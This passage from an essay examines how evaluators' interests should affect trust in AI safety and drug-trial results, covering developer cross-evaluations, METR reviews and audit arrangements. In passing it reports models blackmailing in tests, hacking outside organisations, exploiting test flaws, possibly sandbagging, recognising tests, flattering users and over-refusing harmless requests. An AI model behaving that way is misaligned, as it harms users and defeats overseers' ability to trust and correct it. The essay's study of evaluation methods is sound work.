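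The interested evaluator's report still raised the probability from 0.30 to 0.49. If the evaluator would have raised the alarm whatever it found, the probability should stay at 0.30. "They would say that" is therefore a reason to give a report less weight, perhaps none, but not normally a reason to believe the opposite. People who discount by motive most often commit the genetic fallacy when they go from "the company profits from this finding" to "the finding is false". A very weak alarm is an exception. If an evaluator with every reason to find serious faults reports only a trivial one, there may have been nothing worse to find.

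The reader has to estimate the 0.4, and people who already distrust an evaluator will choose a higher number. With 0.2, the answer would be 0.66. But the calculation replaces an argument about character with a question about how often this evaluator raises false alarms, which its past reports may help to answer.

### Publishing the worst of ten

Selective reporting, described earlier, can also give an evaluator a high false-alarm rate. Suppose each test of a safe model has a 10% chance of producing a false alarm. An evaluator who runs five independent tests and publishes only the most alarming result has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of publishing a false alarm, roughly the 0.4 in the example. With ten tests, the chance is 65% (1 − 0.9^10).

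If each test would also detect an unsafe model 80% of the time, an unsafe model is almost certain to trigger at least one alarm in ten tests. A reader who knew the published alarm had been selected from ten tests would raise their probability that the model is unsafe only from 0.30 to 0.40, while a reader who thought only one test had been run would raise it to 0.77.

Publishing all ten results could reverse the conclusion. On average, a safe model would trigger one alarm and an unsafe model eight, so one alarm and nine all-clears would be strong evidence that the model was safe. Real tests of the same model aren't fully independent, which makes the exact percentages less reliable, but publishing only some of the results can still mislead readers.

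### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Medicine has much better evidence on how interests affect results, because researchers have compared large numbers of trials by who paid for them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, covers 75 papers that made such comparisons for drugs and medical devices. Cochrane is an international organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence.

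They reported most of their findings as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 for favourable results means that if 50 in 100 independently sponsored studies favoured the product, about 64 in 100 sponsored by its manufacturer would.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against other sponsors | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
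| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusion agrees with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

Lundh and colleagues found no difference between company-sponsored studies and others in how researchers had assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. The company-sponsored studies did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that industry sponsorship introduces a bias that the standard checklists can't explain. If they are right, a reader who judges each trial only by its visible methods will miss the bias.

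Medical Xpress (2017) lists ways a sponsor can influence a study, including how it frames the question, analyses the data, selects results and puts "spin" on the conclusions. For example, a company can compare its drug with a weak dose of a rival's and run the trial without any other flaw. The trial will score highly for rigour but give a misleading answer to the question that doctors care about.

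The comparison is weaker because companies don't choose drugs at random. They may pay for trials mainly of drugs that already look promising, in which case some of the extra favourable results are correct. If bias explained the whole difference, about 21% of the favourable results in company-sponsored studies (1 − 1/1.27) wouldn't have been favourable under another sponsor, which is enough to matter but still a minority.

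The ratio also doesn't determine how much a reader should discount a favourable result from a company trial. If half of all new drugs were useful, and independent trials favoured 80% of the useful drugs and 20% of the useless ones, those trials would favour 50% overall, and a favourable result would be four times as likely for a useful drug as for a useless one. Company trials that favoured 63.5% overall would have a rate 1.27 times as high. If they favoured 87% of the useful drugs and 40% of the useless ones, a favourable result would be only about 2.2 times as likely for a useful drug. If they favoured 100% and 27%, it would be about 3.7 times as likely, which is close to the figure for independent trials. To tell which case applied, researchers would need to know which drugs worked.

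The evidence is also weaker for research that summarises other studies. In *Financial conflicts of interest in systematic reviews*, Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019) were uncertain whether reviewers' financial conflicts are associated with the results of their reviews. They still advise readers to prefer reviews without such conflicts and to read the conclusions of the others sceptically.

### "Believe the Data"

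Doctors may discount research because of its sponsor more than researchers would like. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) tested how funding affects doctors' trust in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*. According to *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the *New England Journal of Medicine* blog, 269 specialists in internal medicine read summaries of three invented trials of three invented drugs. The researchers randomly gave each trial high, medium or low rigour by varying features such as its size, blinding and dropout rate. They also randomly named the funder as a drug company or the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or stated that there was no outside funding.

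The doctors could tell good methods from bad and were most willing to prescribe drugs tested in rigorous trials. But even when trials were equally rigorous, they were only about half as willing to prescribe a drug if a company had paid for the trial as they were if the NIH had. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, reports that this worried the researchers, who thought a trial's rigour, not its funding, should be a primary determinant of its credibility.

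The journal's editor-in-chief, Jeffrey Drazen, went further in an accompanying editorial called "Believe the Data", arguing that validity should depend on a trial's design, the quality of its data collection and analysis, and the "fairness of results reporting" (quoted in Brody 2012, *NEJM: Overly Defensive, or Just Naive?*). He added that patients had put themselves at risk to provide the data, and that "we owe them the courtesy of believing the data". According to *Physicians' Healthy Skepticism About Pharma-Funded Research*, he also pointed out that NIH-funded researchers have their own incentives, since a study that changes medical practice can bring promotion and recognition.

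Drazen's list of what makes a trial valid is hard to fault, but readers can't check everything on it. Brody, a bioethicist, objects that journal readers can't judge the fairness of reporting without the raw data. In one case he describes, finding what was misleading in a seven-page article could have required reading 8,500 pages of records. The NEJM post makes the same objection to the experiment. The researchers varied a few visible features, but a real company also decides whether to publish a negative trial, which side effects to report and which treatment to use for comparison. A doctor who trusts a rigorous-looking company trial less may be allowing for those decisions.

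The appeal to patients is weaker. Respect for the volunteers is a reason to use their data well, and believing a company's summary does not respect them if the company reported the data selectively.

Drazen's point about the NIH is better than his critics allow. The marketing blogger who quotes him doubts that a scientist's career incentives can match a drug company's financial ones. They surely can't in money, but they still exist, so "independent" research isn't free of motives. The direction of the incentives may matter more than their size. A scientist's career can benefit from a striking result about almost any drug, while a company's profits depend on a good result for its own.

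Commenting on the NEJM post, a doctor named Thomas Benzoni questioned Drazen's own motives, claiming that his journal makes a lot of money from reprints. Even if that claim is true, this is the genetic fallacy, because Drazen's motives don't affect whether his argument is sound. Readers can see all of its premises, and they don't need to trust him to notice that they can't check whether a trial was reported fairly. Motive matters when somebody asks to be believed about things the reader can't see.

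Later experiments cast doubt on whether doctors routinely discount at all. Kesselheim's doctors knew the study was about funding disclosure, so they may have paid more attention to the disclosures than usual. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, found that disclosing industry funding made no difference to how reliable or relevant they found a trial of an invented drug. Psychiatrists who saw drug company representatives or received industry money tended to find the trial more credible, which suggests readers' own ties may matter too, though the study didn't assign those ties at random. Another randomised trial, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on general practitioners' confidence. If many readers ignore disclosures, printing a funder's name will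 do little to correct for bias, even when correction is justified.

### Accusations of regulatory capture

The sponsor of a drug trial has an obvious interest in its drug succeeding, but AI developers have been accused of profiting from bad news about their own technology.

In a post on October 14, 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve a company's or an industry's interests. In the same post, he blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups, as Pietsch (2025) reports in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

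Sacks was answering an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. According to 404 Media, Clark had called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and urged companies to be open about what they are building. The Decoder reports in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the accusation.

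If Anthropic wanted regulation to shut out startups, as Sacks charged, it should favour the rules that small companies find hardest to meet. Amodei replied that month that Anthropic had supported an exemption in California's SB 53, a law on AI safety, for companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That counts against the charge as Sacks made it, but it doesn't rule out subtler advantages. A company that already publishes long safety reports may find a reporting law cheaper to obey than its large rivals do. A company can also sincerely believe in a policy that benefits it.

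Even if the charge were true, it wouldn't show that AI is safe. It would be a reason to give Anthropic's unsupported warnings less weight, as with the evaluator who gains from alarm, and to look at any data separately. The word "creature" in Clark's essay is easy to separate from data because it is a metaphor. Sacks's position invites similar suspicion, since venture capitalists generally gain when startups face fewer rules. Anthropic's interest in regulation no more refutes Clark than this interest refutes Sacks.

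Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation about a specific report in November 2025. Anthropic had announced that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to automate most of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Senator Chris Murphy responded by urgently calling for regulation. LeCun told Murphy he was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture and were using dubious studies to frighten the public so that open-source models would be regulated out of existence.

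LeCun's reply makes claims about both the study and the motive behind it, but the motive can't show that the study is dubious. Other critics complained, with more reason, that Anthropic had released too few technical details for outsiders to check the attack. Motive deserves some weight in this situation, because the reader has to trust the company about events that only it and the attackers saw.

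The details of the report don't fit LeCun's theory very well, though. The hackers had misused Claude, which is Anthropic's closed product, so the obvious lesson for customers and regulators was about Anthropic. The company also wrote that Claude had overstated its findings and sometimes invented data during the operation, which made the threat look less serious. Someone could still use the episode against open models by arguing that nobody can monitor or cut off a hacker who runs one privately. LeCun also had a stake in the dispute, because he worked for a company that had built much of its AI strategy on releasing open models.

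### Who paid for the biorisk papers

Interests other than financial gain can also affect research. In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) accused a charitable funder of paying for evidence that supported its views. A policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, had argued that some highly capable models may be too dangerous to release openly, partly because they might help people make biological weapons. 1a3orn followed the paper's references to see what evidence supported the claim about weapons.

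Several references led back to one experiment, in which students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four suitable viruses and explained how someone might obtain them. But no group of students tried the same task with only a search engine, so the experiment couldn't show what the chatbots had added. A second study, which appeared while 1a3orn was writing, had people look for ways to obtain the 1918 influenza virus using a modified open model. It also had no search-only group. 1a3orn concluded that these experiments could never have found that open models were harmless.

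This criticism does not depend on assumptions about motive. Anyone can see from the papers that the control group is missing. One of the second study's researchers later agreed that a search-engine control would have made that study substantially more rigorous.

1a3orn then looked at who had funded the organisations involved. Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, had supported nearly all of them.

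| Recipient | Role | Grants according to 1a3orn |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Employed two authors of the student experiment | About $1.4 million |
| Helena | Produced a statement on AI and biosecurity | $0.5 million |
| Author of a paper on AI and biological misuse | Cited in the policy paper | $77,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Cited the student experiment | At least $4 million |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Published the policy paper | At least $5 million |

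These sums come to about $11 million, although the essay puts the total at tens of millions or more. 1a3orn offers two explanations. Open Philanthropy may have sincerely wanted to know about the risk and, through an oversight, funded experiments that couldn't measure it. Or it may have wanted, and got, science just good enough for a footnote in a paper calling for a ban. 1a3orn suggests that the truth may lie somewhere in between.

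The list of grants can't settle the matter, because both explanations predict it. It would also look much the same if funding had no effect on quality. If Open Philanthropy paid for most research on AI and biological weapons at the time, its name would appear on most of the good papers as well as most of the bad ones. To show that the money made a difference, 1a3orn would have had to compare papers the funder supported with papers it didn't, as Lundh and colleagues did for drug trials. The essay's case against the funder therefore lacks a control group, as do the experiments it criticises.

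Some evidence counts against the harsher explanation. The policy paper stated in a footnote that it didn't claim existing models were already too risky, so it wasn't calling for the ban that 1a3orn's opening describes. Open Philanthropy had also funded work arguing that AI contributes little to the risk of biological attack. Better experiments were already under way. A commenter in *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a forum discussion of the essay, noted that the research organisations RAND and Gryphon Scientific were comparing teams that had language models with teams that had only the internet. In January 2024, RAND, which had also received Open Philanthropy money, reported no statistically significant difference between the two groups' attack plans, a result that a funder paying only for alarming findings would be unlikely to welcome.

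The student experiment is still flawed because it had no control group, and that flaw would be just as serious if the researchers had paid for the work themselves.

### What each evaluator stands to gain

A motive is most informative when a reader can say which figure it would affect. Alarming results help Cisco sell its security products, and its study of 15 models also promotes its other work. Conley and Chang group the attacks using Cisco's own taxonomy, which they recommend over broader lists of threats, and direct readers to Cisco's leaderboard for more results. These interests are a reason to wonder whether the attack success rates are too high overall, but they give Cisco no obvious reason to rank Amazon's models above Google's in the conversation test. A reader can therefore discount the rates more than the ranking, though an undisclosed business relationship could change that. Conley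 and Chang also state that their results don't describe finished products with filters, which a company that only wanted to frighten customers would have left out.

In both CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with American models and the CCDH's report on assistance with violence, the publisher had the most to gain from the headline number. The US government has little reason to exaggerate how unsafe models are in general, but it does have a reason to exaggerate the gap between Chinese and American ones. The CCDH, a campaign group that wants regulation, gains from a high average rate of assistance with violence, but probably not from reporting that Claude refused more often than its rivals.

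Developers' motives are harder to infer because the result that benefits them depends on what is being measured. A company that reports how often its current model gives harmful answers usually wants a low number, since customers, insurers and regulators prefer one. It may want a high number when it tests a competitor's model or reports what its own model could do without safeguards. A model that can find dangerous flaws in software sounds valuable to investors and to anyone with software to protect, so a warning about it can also advertise it. Alarm may also build support for laws that burden rivals, which is the advantage Sacks and LeCun had in mind.

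Developers who want a favorable safety result can often get one without misreporting anything. Ren and colleagues, cited by Conley and Chang, found that scores on many popular safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability and the computing power used to train it. They call presenting such gains as progress on safety "safetywashing". A developer that reports mainly these benchmarks can show improvement with each new model, even without extra work on safety. Ren and colleagues found a weaker link with ability for tests of bias and tests in which the attacker adapts to the model, so a developer that publishes those results takes a greater risk of an unfavorable result.

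Critics may attribute opposite interests to the same company. In 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of causing a wave of state regulation. In late 2026, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised it for giving Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Both could be right, since a company's interests change and it may support some state laws but not others. But a reader who can explain any action by the company as self-serving can't use motive as evidence, because that explanation would fit whatever the company did.

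### Findings against interest

People tend to believe an evaluator that reports something damaging to itself. American courts reason similarly when they admit some second-hand statements so harmful to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would not have made them without believing them.

The extra weight such a finding deserves depends on whether it really was against the developer's interest. Suppose the reader who starts with a 30% probability that a model is unsafe sees an alarming report from the model's own developer. A developer that gains only from reassurance might publish such a report with probability 0.5 if the model were unsafe and 0.02 if it were safe. The reader's probability should then rise to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.014), or 0.91, well above the 0.77 that the neutral evaluator's report justified. But if the developer also gains from looking powerful or from supporting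 regulation, the probability of such a report about a safe model might be 0.2, and the reader's probability should rise only to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.14), or 0.52.

The same statement from a company can be better evidence than a neutral report or much worse, depending on a second motive that readers can only guess at. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. The result embarrassed the company and didn't make Claude look better than Google's model, which did just as badly. But it also supported Anthropic's long-standing message that advanced AI needs careful oversight. The published counts and the control condition are better reasons to believe the result than the embarrassment is.

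Amodei has argued that Anthropic's sacrifices show its sincerity. In a reply to Calvin that the newsletter thezvi reprints, he lists actions over the previous year that were expensive for the company. One was filtering biology questions so strictly that legitimate researchers are often blocked and competitors advertise their looser rules. Another was keeping its Mythos models, which had strong hacking abilities, from general release between February and June 2026. Amodei says this probably lost the company a good part of a lead of several months. Calvin's own list includes $500 billion in computing deals and the company's decision to drop a commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risks. Amodei replied that the deals were ordinary business and that the change to the commitment was necessary for flexibility.

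An expensive action is better evidence than a statement, because a company that didn't believe its own warnings would have less reason to lose money over them. Amodei acknowledges that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each item. For instance, holding back a model may reduce sales but also make the model sound formidable, and the estimate of what the delay cost comes from the company. Still, turning away paying biologists seems unlikely to work as advertising.

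The costs, including lost customers, are evidence that Anthropic believes in the danger, but they don't show that the danger exists. A company could spend heavily to guard against a risk it had misjudged. Amodei says the strict filters were a response to worrying results in trials of how much the models help people with biology, and to attempted misuse that the company had blocked. Those trials would be evidence about the risk itself.

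Small admissions deserve particular caution, because an evaluator might concede a minor fault so that readers will accept a large claim elsewhere in the report. The admission gives readers more reason to believe that the fault exists, but little more reason to believe anything else in the report.

A single announcement can also combine a finding that hurts the company with an explanation that helps it. Calvin's list includes a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked into outside organisations. Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later retreated from that wording. Admitting the break-ins was against its interest, though less so if they were likely to come out anyway. Blaming a misconfigured test served its interest, because customers will forgive a set-up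 error more easily than a model with bad aims. Lundh and colleagues found a similar pattern in medicine, where company-sponsored studies were less likely than others to draw conclusions that matched their own results. The admission that Claude broke in therefore deserves extra weight, but the explanation needs support from the logs.

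## What outside checks can establish

Only someone with the logs can check Anthropic's explanation of how Claude came to break into outside organisations. Unless the company publishes the logs or lets an outsider read them, the public has to take its word. Outside checks give readers evidence where they would otherwise need trust, but every kind leaves some doubts.

| Check | Doubt it can remove | Doubt it leaves |
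|---|---|---|
| Releasing prompts and transcripts | Whether the prompts fit their categories and the answers match the report | Whether the evaluator ran other tests and left them out |
| Regrading by others | Whether the grader applied the definition correctly | Whether the definition and the prompts were worth using |
| Fixing the analysis in advance | Whether the evaluator picked a grader, cutoff or counting rule to suit the results | Whether the plan was any good, and whether private trial runs came before it |
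| Tests by a rival | Whether the developer went easy on its own model | Whether the rival's tools suit the model |
| Tests by a paid third party | Whether the developer's staff made mistakes or shaded the results | Whether the tester depends on the developer for money, access or permission to publish |
| Audit required by law | Whether the developer could refuse a check or hide the records that the law covers | Whether the law covers the right risks, and who picks and pays the auditor |

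### Opening the files

An outsider can check a developer's grading without rereading every answer. Suppose a developer publishes 1,000 answers and reports that 80 were harmful. An outsider rereads those 80 and a random 200 of the other 920. She agrees with 60 of the flags and finds four harmful answers among the 200, which suggests that the grader missed about 18 in the 920. Her estimate of the harmful rate is 7.8%, close to the developer's 8%, even though she and the grader probably disagree about nearly 40 answers. Allowing for chance in her sample, the rate by her standard is between about 6.5% and 10.6%. She still doesn't know how the model would answer prompts that the developer didn't send.

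Before testing, an evaluator can also publish a plan that names the prompts, the grader, the cutoff and the number of tries. The evaluator then can't quietly switch to whichever grader gives the better figure. But some problems appear only once the results are in. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a case from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time a person would need. GPT-5.4 first appeared to manage tasks of about 13 hours. People then read its work and found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Removing those successes cut the estimate to about six hours.

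A plan that forbade any later change would have left the figure at 13 hours. The remedy is to publish both figures and explain the difference, so readers can see how much the figure depends on the reviewers' judgement.

### Two rivals swap tests

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on August 27. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both compared the results with those of their own models. They ran the tests through the public API, and each company relaxed some of the filters around its models to make the tests possible.

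OpenAI (2025) tried to make Anthropic's models and its own reveal secrets, break instructions, answer forbidden questions and invent facts. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got a perfect score for protecting a password. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made up more answers. OpenAI also ran 13 scenarios, 100 times each, that tempted a model to deceive, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

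For *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic had a version of Claude play the user and invent the situations. The researchers averaged scores over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. They judged that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better overall, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with misuse. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. o3 was the most likely to refuse harmless requests. It clearly did so in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

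Both companies published results that favoured their competitor, which is some evidence that they did not rig the exercise. But they had exchanged results before publication, and both gained from appearing responsible.

OpenAI's jailbreak test shows how much a rival's grader can affect a model's results. The test used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations, and the automatic grader put the Claude models slightly behind o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read many of the answers and concluded that grading errors accounted for most of the gap. The grader made mistakes on every model but more often on Claude, typically when the model redirected a request to something safe instead of refusing outright. In one test, a landlord who despised disabled people and other groups asked what to tell prospective tenants instead of the truth. Sonnet 4 declined and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful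 criteria such as credit history and told the landlord to apply them to everyone, and the grader marked this as a failure.

Anthropic's grader was Claude Opus 4, so Claude was grading its own answers as well as those of competing models. Bowman and colleagues hid the models' names from the grader, although a model occasionally identified itself. Even without names, a Claude grader might favour answers that sound like Claude's. The researchers called the absolute scores meaningless because they depended on 250 fairly arbitrary starting prompts, and withheld the scores for deception because the grader often failed to follow those scenarios.

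Each company's test setup also suited some models better than others. Anthropic had designed its text-only system for tool use around Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of all conversations, often by saying they would use a tool and then not using it, which made them look less capable than they were. OpenAI's tests probably favored Claude, because its testers had developed many of them by attacking OpenAI's own models. A prompt that someone kept because it fooled a GPT model is less likely to fool Claude. OpenAI acknowledged this when Claude did best at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones.

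Neither company claimed a precise comparison, which was wise because whether o3 looked safer than Claude in Anthropic's own results depended on the test. In the long conversations, o3 generally did as well as the Claude models or better. When Anthropic ran another automated tester that tended to hold many short conversations, o3 no longer had an advantage.

The exercise was better at finding gaps in coverage. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's tests explored unfamiliar subjects such as whistleblowing, in which a model reports apparent wrongdoing to outsiders. Bowman and colleagues still expect such exchanges to remain a small part of their testing, because they take a lot of organising and each team has to work with models it doesn't know well. They consider publishing test materials a more practical way to reach many evaluators.

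### OpenAI's playbook

In its May 29, 2026 playbook, OpenAI advises outside evaluators to decide what claim they want to support before they choose a set-up. An evaluator may want to know whether a model can do something at all, whether its safeguards withstand attack, or how it compares with other models. The choice of claim affects the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry.

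To find out what a model can do, an evaluator should use the strongest realistic harness and a generous budget. In a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. A low score on the smaller budget would therefore have shown only the minimum the model could do. For a comparison, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. A test of safeguards should simulate the strongest attacker that the claim covers.

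OpenAI also wants evaluators to check whether a model cheated, refused, had seen the answers before, faced a broken question or deliberately did badly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked GPT-5.5 for deliberately poor performance by leading it to believe that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but it showed signs of suspecting an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with none in the control condition. Reporting only that the model answered correctly would have been more reassuring than the evidence justified.

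Much of this advice overlaps with the reporting standards described earlier, and an evaluator who followed it would produce a better report. But it leaves out a good deal. For example, OpenAI doesn't try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developers' or users' intentions, though much of the 2025 exercise was about that. OpenAI also suggests its own Codex software as a common harness for comparing coding models. Anthropic's experience with a Claude-based system is a reason for caution, since Codex may suit OpenAI's models best.

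The playbook's larger omission is the evaluator's relationship with the developer. It has no rules about who pays for the test, what happens if the developer dislikes the result, or who decides whether to publish it. An evaluator could follow every recommendation under a contract that lets the developer withhold the report from the public.

### Access, money and permission to publish

METR's work with Anthropic shows how these terms vary. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. But developers give it access to models and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as testing. This support ties METR to developers less closely than a fee would, but its work would be harder if a developer withdrew it.

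The terms on publication matter at least as much. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they based their October review for METR only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor edits after the company commented but changed none of their conclusions.

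That statement is reassuring about this review, but readers can't see reviews that a company has vetoed. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews, four of them critical, and the developer blocks two of the critical ones. Readers see eight reviews, of which a quarter are critical instead of 40%, and can't tell from them that two are missing. METR has published several criticisms of Anthropic, so the company evidently doesn't block them all, but a contract without a veto would remove the doubt about whether it blocks any.

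In November, METR published another review after a much deeper investigation. Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview its employees. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted material, so readers would at least know about any gap.

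Anthropic used its right to redact. "We redacted a lot", wrote Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. He may well be right, but it also means that the public has to rely more on METR as METR's access deepens.

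Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, can request an outside review of the risk report. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust hadn't done so when the August report came out.

### A sound conclusion from weak evidence

METR's reviews also show why "an outside group agreed" can be a misleading summary. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. It based this partly on a survey about how people used the model.

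METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR had previously found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". One response can matter in a sample that small, and a plan written beforehand would have specified how to treat a blank. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself.

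METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, yet it agreed that the risk was very low. By May it had results from its own tests of Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. The claim was probably true, although the evidence in Anthropic's report wasn't enough to make the report credible.

The order of events matters too. Some of the evidence that persuaded METR appeared only after Anthropic had released the model. That evidence shows that the company's conclusion was probably right, but not that the company had enough grounds for it at the time of release. METR published one review of the report it first received and another of the expected corrections, and it told readers to use the review of the original report. Without that separation, a developer could fix a fault after an outsider found it, and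 the review would make the first version look better than it was.

METR (2026) had also disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning in March, when it reviewed a report on sabotage by the same model. Its main doubt was how well the company's tests would detect bad behaviour, since the model might recognise them as tests. Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the public version for that review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

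In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". According to the newsletter thezvi, METR's October review of that assessment questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. METR's November review of the section on automated research was also mixed. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The possible crossing is the finding most relevant to the next model, and a summary that said only that METR agreed the risk was low would omit it.

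### A resignation at OpenAI

Reviewers who see only documents and data may not learn how a company makes its decisions, but former employees can sometimes tell them. In October 2026, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, where he had led the writing of the safety reports for each major launch. He had overseen 12 of these reports in three and a half years and led the drafting of the framework the company uses to judge dangerous capabilities.

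In an essay quoted by thezvi, Robinson argues that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough, because of their culture more than any particular rule. He writes that laboratories should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of protection so that one human error can't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had ever had experience making aircraft fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down. Before developers build much more capable systems, he also wants new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching.

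OpenAI employees responded individually. Joshua Achiam called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct" and wrote that practices suited to the models of 2025 were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. An employee who posts as roon defended the company's habit of releasing models step by step and learning from their use. A former colleague who agreed with Robinson had criticised that approach.

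Robinson was in a good position to know how OpenAI produced its reports, and he gave up his job to make the criticism. But the passages that thezvi quotes don't accuse the company of publishing false figures. A percentage in a system card could be accurate even if the company had too few people trained in preventing accidents. His account gives more reason to doubt that OpenAI would act well on a worrying result than to doubt the result itself. An auditor could also check his statement about colleagues against staff records without sharing his view of the culture.

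### Audits promised and graded

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. The institute found that the leading companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, "genuinely independent audits" and clear rules about who decides. It credited Anthropic with a commitment to third-party audits and urged Google DeepMind and Meta to set up auditing arrangements.

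The institute describes itself as an independent non-profit, but it also campaigns for limits on advanced AI. It organised the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions were met, and companies earn marks on one indicator for endorsing it. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute. Companies also earn marks for answering the institute's survey. The seven outside experts who assigned the grades could weigh the evidence as they saw fit, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how far they disagreed. Readers can rely less on the institute for the finding on audits, because they can check the published frameworks for an independent auditor themselves.

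The index covers evidence only up to June 3, before the companies made new promises. In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with continuing access. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. METR's autumn reviews don't show how well this works. McCandlish wrote that the November project began well before the commitment and was separate from it. The October reviewers didn't have the access that Anthropic has since described, but they expect different terms in future.

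On September 29, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit reports that it is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. A company that dismissed its auditor after a bad report would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty.

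A law could give an auditor the power to demand records and forbid the company to suppress the findings, but the auditor might still not be independent. American law required Enron to have its accounts audited, but did not ensure that the auditor could afford to refuse to approve them. Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron, earned about as much from the company in consulting fees as it did from the audit.

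### What an audit inherits

Sceptics may object that an auditor who accepts a developer's harm definitions and graders also accepts their mistakes. For example, an auditor asked only to check the "hibiscus" count from the first section would certify a percentage that is accurate but useless.

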